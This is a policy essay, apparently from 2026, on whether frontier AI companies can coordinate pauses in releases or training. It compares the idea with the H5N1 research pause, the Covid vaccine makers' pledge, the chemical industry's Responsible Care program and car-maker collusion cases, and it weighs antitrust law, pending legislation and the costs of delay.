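H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. A US advisory board on biosecurity wanted the journals to leave key details out of the published results.

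On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced that for 60 days they would stop making H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals and stop experimenting with the ones they had already made (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, 2012). Grady knew of only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, which involved recombinant DNA (*Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, 2012).

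Fouchier acknowledged that the organizers feared the government might stop the work. US agencies that conducted or funded such research agreed to observe the pause, which gave it more force than a letter alone. The 60-day length was a compromise. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both studies, said that researchers didn't want an open-ended moratorium. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, thought 60 days was too short to agree on an international plan.

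Osterholm was right. In February, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for further work. The researchers agreed, so a pause that had a fixed end now depended on decisions by several governments. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country. They wanted to find out which other mutations let the virus adapt to mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in nature.

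The pause ended on January 23, 2013, after 369 days. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They told scientists not to restart where the authorities hadn't decided, which included the United States and any US-funded work abroad. Fouchier could resume within weeks the part of his research that NIH didn't fund, while Kawaoka had to wait, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). An AI pause that ended country by country would give each company a reason to press its own government for a quick decision.

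Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. The criticism is fair, since the researchers who announced that the pause had achieved its aims also wanted to get back to work. Anthropic has the same conflict of interest when it judges whether its misuse filters are good enough to end its hold on releases.

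Publication was also an imperfect check. In May 2013, a team in Harbin, China, published work on 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus, some of which spread between guinea pigs. The team wrote that it had finished the experiments before the pause began, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Lab-made H5N1-H1N1 viruses spread in guinea pigs*. That may well be true, but a reader can't tell from a paper when the experiments took place. For AI models, annawang proposes sending a digital fingerprint to an auditor, but this would solve the dating problem only if the developer sent one for every model.

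The leading researchers in both scientific pauses probably also lost little by pausing, because none of them gave up being first. Cohen and Boyer had already spliced their genes, and Fouchier and Kawaoka had already submitted their papers. An AI company that pauses just before releasing a model, however, may give up being first.

### From a voluntary pause to a ban on funding

In February 2013, the US health department issued rules for funding H5N1 research of this kind. Among other things, the rules required that the virus could arise naturally and that there was no safer way to answer the research question. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) treats the first condition as the most important. If a virus would never arise outside the laboratory, studying it brings little benefit, and the main danger comes from the research itself.

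A second pause followed in 2014, after leading government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and bird flu samples. On October 17, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent work. Researchers already working under a government contract had to stop, while those with grants were only asked to, according to the U.S. Government's Q&A on the policy. Officials expected a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took 38 months. NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

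One difficulty was deciding what the rules should cover. The 2013 and 2014 rules named particular viruses. In 2016, the advisory board proposed covering any research that could reasonably be expected to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen, whatever pathogen the scientists started with. Alaga and Schuett left a similar choice open for AI, where a pause could cover models of a certain size or models with a certain ability.

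Some researchers objected that nobody can know a pathogen's properties before making it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on what people can reasonably expect beforehand. This is sensible but leaves a lot to judgment. The health department reviewed only four projects in about seven years under the rules that replaced the pause. In 63 of 361 responses to a separate survey, biosafety professionals indicated that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the rules were missing most of this research.

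NIH used a more concrete trigger in a grant that funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, China. If a hybrid virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original virus, the laboratory had to stop and report it. A threshold like this avoids arguments about definitions because it compares the new virus with a known one. AI companies could compare a new model with its predecessor on a dangerous task. But NIH relied on the laboratory to report its own results, and an AI company competing with rivals would have more reason than the laboratory to hide its results.

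The US government went much further in the summer of 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Chinese site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) describes a ban on federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that makes a pathogen more transmissible. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

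Even some scientists who favor tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict.

The flu researchers paused in 2012 partly to avoid government action, but the pause didn't give them lasting protection from regulation. The government eventually banned funding for much of this work, probably more because of the pandemic and the dispute over its origin than because of anything the researchers did.

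These US policies apply only to research that the government funds. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so withholding research grants would barely affect them.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

Companies racing to develop a Covid-19 vaccine stood to make large profits, and the government added to the pressure to hurry. In August 2020, President Trump said he was optimistic about having a vaccine by November 3, the day of the US election. The head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines in the US, then said it might authorize one before Phase 3 trials were complete, according to SouthGATV's *9 vaccine makers sign safety pledge in race for Covid-19 vaccine*. Each maker was seeking at least 30,000 volunteers for these large final trials.

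On September 8, 2020, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi jointly promised to apply for approval or emergency authorization only after a Phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective, The BMJ reported. They hoped this would "help ensure public confidence" in how regulators evaluate vaccines, according to Nordic Life Science's *Pharma giants sign COVID-19 vaccine safety pledge* (2020).

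The pledge had no penalties, and not every developer signed. Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge* named two that hadn't, Russia's Gamaleya Institute and China's Sinovac. Russia and China had already begun giving people vaccines under emergency programs, before completing final testing (BGR's *Here's the safety pledge that 9 coronavirus vaccine makers just signed* (2020)). The nine companies could ignore these rivals because neither vaccine was likely to win quick approval in the United States. AI companies have less protection from competitors that don't sign, because customers almost anywhere can download a Chinese model the day it comes out.

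On October 6, the FDA told vaccine makers how much safety data it wanted before an emergency authorization. At least half of the participants in a trial had to have been followed for two months after their last dose. The first two vaccines then reached Americans on this schedule:

| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| First Phase 3 results | November 9 | November 16 |
| Application to the FDA | November 20 | November 30 |
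| Emergency authorization | December 11 | December 18 |

The pledge itself probably didn't delay any application. Neither vaccine had Phase 3 results until after the election, so the pledge could have delayed an application only if a company would otherwise have applied without them. From October 6, the FDA's requirement would probably have blocked such an application anyway.

The pledge did make political interference harder. Officials who wanted a vaccine before the election needed a company to apply for authorization, and after September 8 none of the nine could do so early without publicly breaking its word. The pledge may also have helped the FDA insist on two months of safety data, because no leading company was asking for less. Mezher (2020), in *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions*, reported the pledge alongside the agency's own efforts to reassure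 the public.

The Covid-19 vaccine pause resembles the AI race more than the other two do. A few rich companies were at similar stages, and each wanted to be first. A breach would also have been obvious, because a company can't get authorization without showing the regulator its data. A promise not to release an AI model before testing is finished would be nearly as easy to check, as long as the tests were public.

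The main difference is that the vaccine makers promised little beyond what regulators normally required. They didn't have to negotiate a safety standard, since they could refer to trials that met the requirements of "expert regulatory authorities such as FDA". When the FDA asked for two months of follow-up, the pledge arguably covered that too. AI companies have no equivalent of a Phase 3 trial and no agency with the FDA's experience to judge the results, so they would have to agree on which tests to use and who should judge them.

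AstraZeneca also suspended a trial that week because a participant had an unexplained illness, according to DW's *COVID vaccine producers pledge to stick to normal rules* (2020). The other companies continued their trials, whereas Alaga and Schuett's scheme for AI would have required a company with a similar product to stop too. Vaccine makers could do without such a rule because an illness in one trial puts that trial's volunteers at risk, while a dangerous ability in one AI model suggests that similar models may soon have it.

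### An industry promise without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a less encouraging precedent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt more than 100 management practices, such as working continually to reduce waste. But members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

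King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They used the toxic emissions data that American factories have to report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product. Then they checked whether companies in the program improved faster each year than the rest.

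The members improved more slowly than other companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong, perhaps because membership made them look as careful as everyone else. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, though, the members improved no faster than before, while other companies sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned public attention towards the companies that hadn't joined.

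The paper is cautious about claiming that the program slowed improvement, because the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the program failed to speed it up. In a stricter test that allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and others was no longer statistically significant. That test had little data to draw on, because it depended on companies that joined or left, and most members belonged throughout. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

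The White House accord of September 2026 also lacks penalties. It does require an outside auditor or evaluator, which Responsible Care did not when King and Lenox studied it. But the law required chemical companies to publish their emissions, while AI companies have no comparable duty to report everything their models do during training, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if the accord failed in the same way.

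King and Lenox contrast the chemical program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nuclear industry body that Askell and colleagues also discuss. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessments of plants, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear plants also faced less competition than chemical companies, so the threat of a shutdown may not be the only reason the institute did better than the chemical program.

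Responsible Care has since added outside checks. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen 6% since 2017. Without figures for companies outside the program, it is unclear how much the audits contributed to that decline.

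## Competition law and three agreements between car makers

The vaccine makers took little legal risk in 2020, because they promised little more than regulators already expected of them. AI companies that agree to delay releasing models could be breaking the law, because competition law (called antitrust law in the US) treats an agreement between rivals to sell less or later much like an agreement to raise prices.

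In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes two ways for a court to judge an agreement between competitors. Under the *rule of reason*, which covers most cases, the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. An agreement to hold back products looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

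The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments and customers can all sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement is exempt if it meets four conditions:

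- it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- it restricts competition no more than necessary;
- it doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The last condition would be the hardest for a pause to meet. A pause works only if every leading company joins, but then none of them would be competing on new models. The companies could argue that they would still compete on price and on the models they already sell. If they lost that argument, the European Commission could fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide annual sales.

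### Pollution controls, 1969

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. According to the complaint, they had agreed that no company would install a new device before a date they had all accepted.

One allegation was that in 1964 the companies agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls couldn't be ready before the 1967 model year, even though they could have fitted them to 1966 cars. That June, California approved devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers then met the earlier date with their own equipment.

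The car makers settled later in 1969 without a trial, a fine or an admission of guilt. The court order barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on those controls. It also required them to license their patents on pollution-control devices free of charge.

### Diesel exhaust, 2021

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for colluding with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust. From 2009 to 2014, the three companies met to discuss AdBlue, a fluid that a car injects into its exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills and so remove more of these gases. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should run between refills. In doing so, they assured one another that none of them would make cars that cleaned their exhaust much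 better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel.

For the first time, the Commission treated an agreement about technical development alone as a cartel. The companies had not agreed on prices, and the Commission didn't accuse them of agreeing to break emission limits. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank and common quality standards for the fluid.

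### Automatic brakes, 2016

In March 2016, 20 car makers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard. These systems brake by themselves when a crash is imminent. The car makers reached the agreement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. They had until September 1, 2022 for nearly all cars and light trucks, and three more years for heavier trucks. The regulator expected the agreement to make the systems standard three years sooner than a formal rule would.

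Ten makers met the target for lighter vehicles by the end of 2020. In December 2023 the institute reported that all 20 had fitted the brakes to at least 95% of the lighter vehicles they built in the year from September 2022. The institute has found that such brakes cut rear-end crashes by about half. Some makers would probably have fitted them without the agreement, because the institute required them for its best safety ratings.

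The standard was low. A car could pass by slowing by 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour. In 2024 the regulator issued a rule requiring cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. Consumer groups had argued in 2016 that a promise would be weaker than a rule. The rule did set a stricter standard, but it came eight years later.

### An earliest date or a latest date

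The braking agreement set the latest date for adding a safety feature, and any maker could add it sooner or build a better one. In the 1960s, by contrast, the government alleged that car makers had agreed on the earliest date, so that none could get ahead of the others. The diesel makers similarly kept one another from doing better than a shared standard.

AI companies could copy the braking agreement by promising to have outside evaluators or certain misuse filters in place by a given date. Each company could still release a model whenever it liked and adopt stricter safeguards than the others. The White House accord consists mostly of such promises.

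A joint deployment delay sets an earliest date, which makes it closer in form to the alleged agreement of the 1960s. The car makers held back equipment that protected the public, whereas AI companies would hold back products that might endanger it, but a court that applies the per se rule doesn't consider this difference in purpose.

Officials' involvement wouldn't necessarily protect AI companies either. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had known of it and tacitly approved it.

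### Separate pauses, contracts and auditors

Felstead applies US law to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, in which a dangerous test result at one company would stop similar work at the others. Pausing raises little legal concern if each company decides for itself, even when public pressure pushes them all to pause. Section 1 requires an agreement, and courts have refused to infer one merely because rivals watch each other and behave alike. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 were probably legally safe for this reason.

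A contract to pause is much riskier, because the companies would be promising one another to limit research and supply. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the features that make a pause work also make it easier to prosecute. Commitments, notices to rivals, checks and penalties are all evidence that an agreement exists.

Under the shared-auditor version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and its tests leave little to judgment. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might treat the contracts as a single agreement among rivals. The risk would be lower if the auditor tested every company's models and stopped work only on those that failed, which is close to ordinary product certification.

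If a law required the pause, the companies would not be conspiring by obeying it. Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act already takes this approach to testing by requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks.

Conditional commitments fall somewhere between a unilateral decision and a contract. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's policy research arm, wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A rival that paused in response could appear to have accepted an offer, even without signing anything. Even an offer that nobody accepts carries some legal risk. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for suggesting on an investor call that it and its main rival stop a price war.

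OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it has a similar problem. Felstead thinks stopping could count as OpenAI's own decision. Assisting the rival would probably need the rival's consent, and an agreement to help one competitor by withdrawing from the market could break section 1.

### Whether safety is a defense

Companies that avoided the per se rule would still need to show a benefit to weigh against the harm to competition, and safety might not count. Felstead's main precedent is a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society's ethics code banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good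 for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

Felstead sees some merit in the view that AI is different because its worst risks would fall on people who never bought anything from the companies. Someone buying a building can pay a better engineer to make it safer, but nobody can pay to be safe from a model that a stranger is using. This is a good reason to limit competition, but the engineers could have made the same argument about people who walk past a building. A court might prefer to leave the decision to Congress.

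The companies could also argue that customers will buy powerful AI only if they trust it, so a pause helps the market grow. This argument fits the rule of reason better because the claimed benefit is more trade rather than protection from trade. But the companies would need evidence, and customers have kept buying.

### How legal risk weakens a promise

In the two-company game, waiting together brings each company 8 units, and rushing alone brings 7 after the fine. If waiting together also carries an expected legal cost of more than 1 unit, each company does better by rushing alone, so the promise fails. A 20% chance of a lawsuit that costs 10 units would be enough, because its expected cost is 2 units.

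The fine might also be unenforceable. Under Article 101, an illegal agreement is automatically void, and American courts generally won't enforce the illegal terms of a contract. Alaga and Schuett's penalties tied to revenue would then be worthless, and a company that rushed alone would again get 10. It could sign the agreement, wait for its rivals to stop, keep going, and then argue in court that the contract had always been illegal.

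### What guidance or an exemption would change

Governments could reduce the legal risk in several ways.

| Measure | Effect on a joint delay | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidelines | Companies know how federal agencies would judge it | Customers and states can still sue, and a new administration can withdraw the guidelines |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states its present intentions about one plan | As above, and the department can change its mind |
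| Broader research exemption | The rule of reason applies, and damages can be single instead of triple | A court may still find that the harm outweighs the benefit |
| Security exemption | Companies have a full defense if they meet its conditions | They must prove their purpose |
| Legal duty to pause | No agreement is necessary | None under antitrust law for doing what the law requires |

The first of these used to exist. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for agreements they would normally leave alone. One covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. Another covered groups with no more than 20% of the market. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier developers. Both zones were designed for agreements that left out plenty of competitors,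 but a pause needs nearly all of them to join.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. On February 23, 2026 they asked for comments on possible new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, replied to the agencies by asking for clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

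A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department will answer that it doesn't currently plan to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that companies haven't asked because they fear the department would decline to say, which would leave them no safer and draw attention to their plan.

Congress created the research exemption in 1984 and widened it in 1993. It protects joint research and testing, so it probably already covers companies that design safety tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

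European law also has an exemption for joint research, but the reasons for it fit a pause badly. The regulation, which Felstead quotes, is based on the expectation that consumers will gain from new products and "a quicker launch", whereas a pause would delay the launch.

### The bill in Congress

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the bill that would most help AI companies agree to a joint delay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let rivals share information about AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but wouldn't have to wait for approval.

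The bill's list of risks includes theft by hostile states, serious help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Recursive self-improvement counts if it creates a substantial risk of any of these. The list would cover most of the reasons Amodei has given for pacing.

A company that used the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. No more than an "insubstantial part" of the action could serve any other purpose. This test is demanding because a company that joins a pause also saves money on training and stops rivals from overtaking it, and a plaintiff would argue that those were reasons too. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by helping a hostile state catch up.

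The weakest part of the bill is its secrecy. The government would have to withhold the notices from the public, so customers might never learn that their suppliers had agreed to delay a product. Details of a vulnerability should stay secret, but there is usually no need to hide the existence or length of a delay. The bill's explicit exclusion of price-fixing and market division also applies only to information sharing, not to agreements on delay. The exclusive-purpose test should rule out most such abuses, but repeating the exclusion for agreements on delay would do no harm.

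The bill's sponsors have said little about delays. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, emphasizes Chinese espionage and doesn't mention joint delays. Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund all welcomed the bill. Some of them may like the information sharing much more than the power to pause.

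A House version, introduced the same day, had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Representative Bob Latta had proposed an amendment with a similar exemption, which would have required notice to the FTC as well (House Rules Committee, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill.

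### Mixed signals from Washington

In March, Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser at the White House, said that enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, where at least five frontier developers were competing (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). Three weeks later, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but without unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

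Officials became more hostile once the companies began calling for a joint slowdown. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. The administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

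A company that believes a slowdown is urgent could reasonably and sincerely ask for both a law and, because laws take years, permission to act in the meantime. An exemption that expired when the law took effect would suit such a company. Ferguson's suspicion would be justified if a company resisted an expiry date.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their main evidence is that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly supported the essay on the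 day it appeared.

The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for rules. They trace the alleged agreement to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July staff statement.

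The case looks weak on the public evidence. In their posts, the executives supported a slowdown but didn't promise to hold anything back. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the companies had done what Amodei asked.

Even then, the damages might be bearable. If a joint delay of two months made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% less to 10 million people, they would lose $40 million in total, or $120 million after tripling. Losses to business customers could add a lot to that. But companies that sign computing deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford the damages, and may worry more about years of litigation and the internal documents it would expose.

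### An excuse or a real obstacle

Some people think the companies exaggerate the legal danger. Altman said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work, and Hanley and Rao called the request for one a ruse. Felstead, who favors clearer rules, accepts that most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. Companies already cooperate on safety a lot. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and nobody seems to have sued them over it.

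However, an article in Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often name their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. This evidence is secondhand, and the employees spoke off the record. It is still believable, because lawyers may be blamed if a risky agreement they approved leads to a lawsuit, but not if a safety project never happens.

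The fear is more justified for a contract to delay releases than for shared tests, incident reports or evaluators. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver that covered only conversations would not protect an agreement to delay releases, which carries the most legal risk.

The case against an exemption is that it could shelter a cartel. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another wanted regulation instead, arguing that the big developers had shown that their incentives didn't lead them to protect the public. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't name the experts or give exact numbers, so their answers are more useful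 as arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

The 1969 allegations show why the worry is serious. Companies can gain from a joint delay even if it makes nobody safer, because each saves the cost of developing a product it would otherwise have needed to keep up. AI companies could be strongly tempted, since their training runs are very expensive. They could also use a pause to sell existing models for longer, while the agreement kept smaller signatories from catching up.

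Guidance alone wouldn't fix the problem, because customers or states could still sue over a delay, and it would remain unsettled how a court would interpret the engineers' case. One of the Chamber's experts objected to any approach in which agencies weigh lost competition against safety, arguing that they have no expertise in safety and might soon be weighing other social goals too. Under the Banks–Schiff bill, a court would still have to judge the companies' purpose, but Congress would already have decided that reducing certain AI risks can justify a delay.

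Opposition to an exemption may also depend on how narrow it is. As head of the antitrust division, Gail Slater saw no case for exempting AI companies on national security grounds, according to MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms*. The press release for the Banks–Schiff bill quotes "Gale Slater" of the think tank American Compass, apparently the same person, calling the bill's exemption "well crafted".

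An American exemption would not protect companies from the European Commission, which can act against agreements that affect sales in Europe, wherever the companies made them. Developers that wanted to delay a worldwide release together would also need some assurance from the Commission. Its advice to the diesel makers on what they could lawfully share is a precedent, although that advice covered filler necks and fluid quality, not release dates.

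## What waiting costs in innovation and in the lead over China

Competition law treats a joint delay as a harm to customers, and they do lose something when every company waits. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow more alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Even if he is right, customers may still have to wait longer for better AI.

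When AI companies wait, users get the benefits later, the companies earn the revenue later, researchers get less done, and developers outside the agreement gain ground. The size of each effect depends on what a company promises.

| Commitment | Benefits to users | Revenue | Research | Ground lost to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment delay | The new model arrives later | Postponed | Little lost if staff can use the model | Mostly customers |
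| Pause in a training run | The next model arrives later | Postponed | Some lost, depending on what else stops | Customers and some capability |
| Waiting period before internal use | Later models arrive a little later | Hardly affected at first | Slower in every generation | Capability, building up over time |
| Research compute cap | Later models arrive much later, but companies can serve more people with current ones | Partly replaced by extra sales | A large cut | Possibly a lot of capability |

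### Who pays when companies wait together

Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services a year and has a new model that would add $50 million a week in sales. If it alone delays the release by four weeks, it loses $200 million in sales. If 5% of its existing business also moves to a rival with a better model, it loses another $500 million a year. If every rival waits too, customers have no better model to switch to, and the company loses only the $200 million.

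Each company therefore loses less by delaying jointly than by delaying alone. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and a joint delay would spare it much of that loss.

Unlike the companies, customers lose more from a joint delay than from a lone one, because they can't switch to a rival's better model. A joint delay preserves the companies' ability to pay for future research, but it still slows innovation, and may slow it more than a lone delay would because no rival keeps working at full speed.

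### What the delayed benefits are worth

Amodei takes the downside of waiting seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Good estimates of what the public loses from a delay are hard to find. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modeled the finances of data centers and found that a one-year delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Removing the usual state tax incentives would cost about 60% as much as the delay. These estimates suggest that leaving expensive chips idle would be a costly way to pause. But they measure an investor's losses from opening a data center late, so they are little help in estimating what patients or other users would lose.

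How much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to save lives overall depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. For a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths each year, and that delaying AI progress by a year delays this benefit by a full year. Then 6 million more people would die because of the delay. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by 0.375 points.

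Accepting the delay therefore makes sense for anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is several percent and that a year of safety work would cut it noticeably, but not for anyone who thinks the risk is negligible. The calculation leaves out economic gains, lesser disasters and future generations. It probably also overstates the medical benefits lost to delay, because clinical trials and manufacturing take time however good the models are.

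Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. On these assumptions, even that short a delay in medical progress would mean 30,000 to 50,000 deaths. It therefore matters a lot whether companies use the time well, and whether they withhold the whole model or only its dangerous uses.

### Whether progress jumps when a pause ends

A common objection to pausing large training runs is that companies will keep buying chips and improving their methods during the pause, then use everything at once when it ends.

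Suppose better chips and methods together multiply the effective computing power of the largest training run by 9 each year. If companies stop large runs for six months but change nothing else, their first run after the pause can have three times the effective computing power of a run at the start. Capabilities return to roughly where they would have been, but in one step, and safety researchers never get to study the models in between. If the agreement also slows progress in chips and methods to a factor of 3 a year, the step is only about 1.7 times, and capabilities end up three months behind where they would have been.

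The objection that progress will catch up as soon as a pause ends is strong against a pause that covers only large training runs. But it weakens the complaint about innovation lost to the same pause, because if progress catches up, little research has been lost.

Supporters of pacing reply that companies would use the time for safety work and serving customers. Serving customers reduces what companies lose by waiting, but it doesn't shrink the jump in capabilities afterward, because a company can move the chips it used for customers back to research, and the extra revenue may buy more chips.

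Safety work is a better answer, but what researchers learn from current models may not apply to much more capable ones. Companies could reduce that risk by ending a pause gradually. They could raise effective computing power by 44% three times, with tests after each step, instead of tripling it at once. They would need to agree on the steps beforehand, because each company would want to go straight to the largest training run when the pause ended.

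### How far behind Chinese developers are

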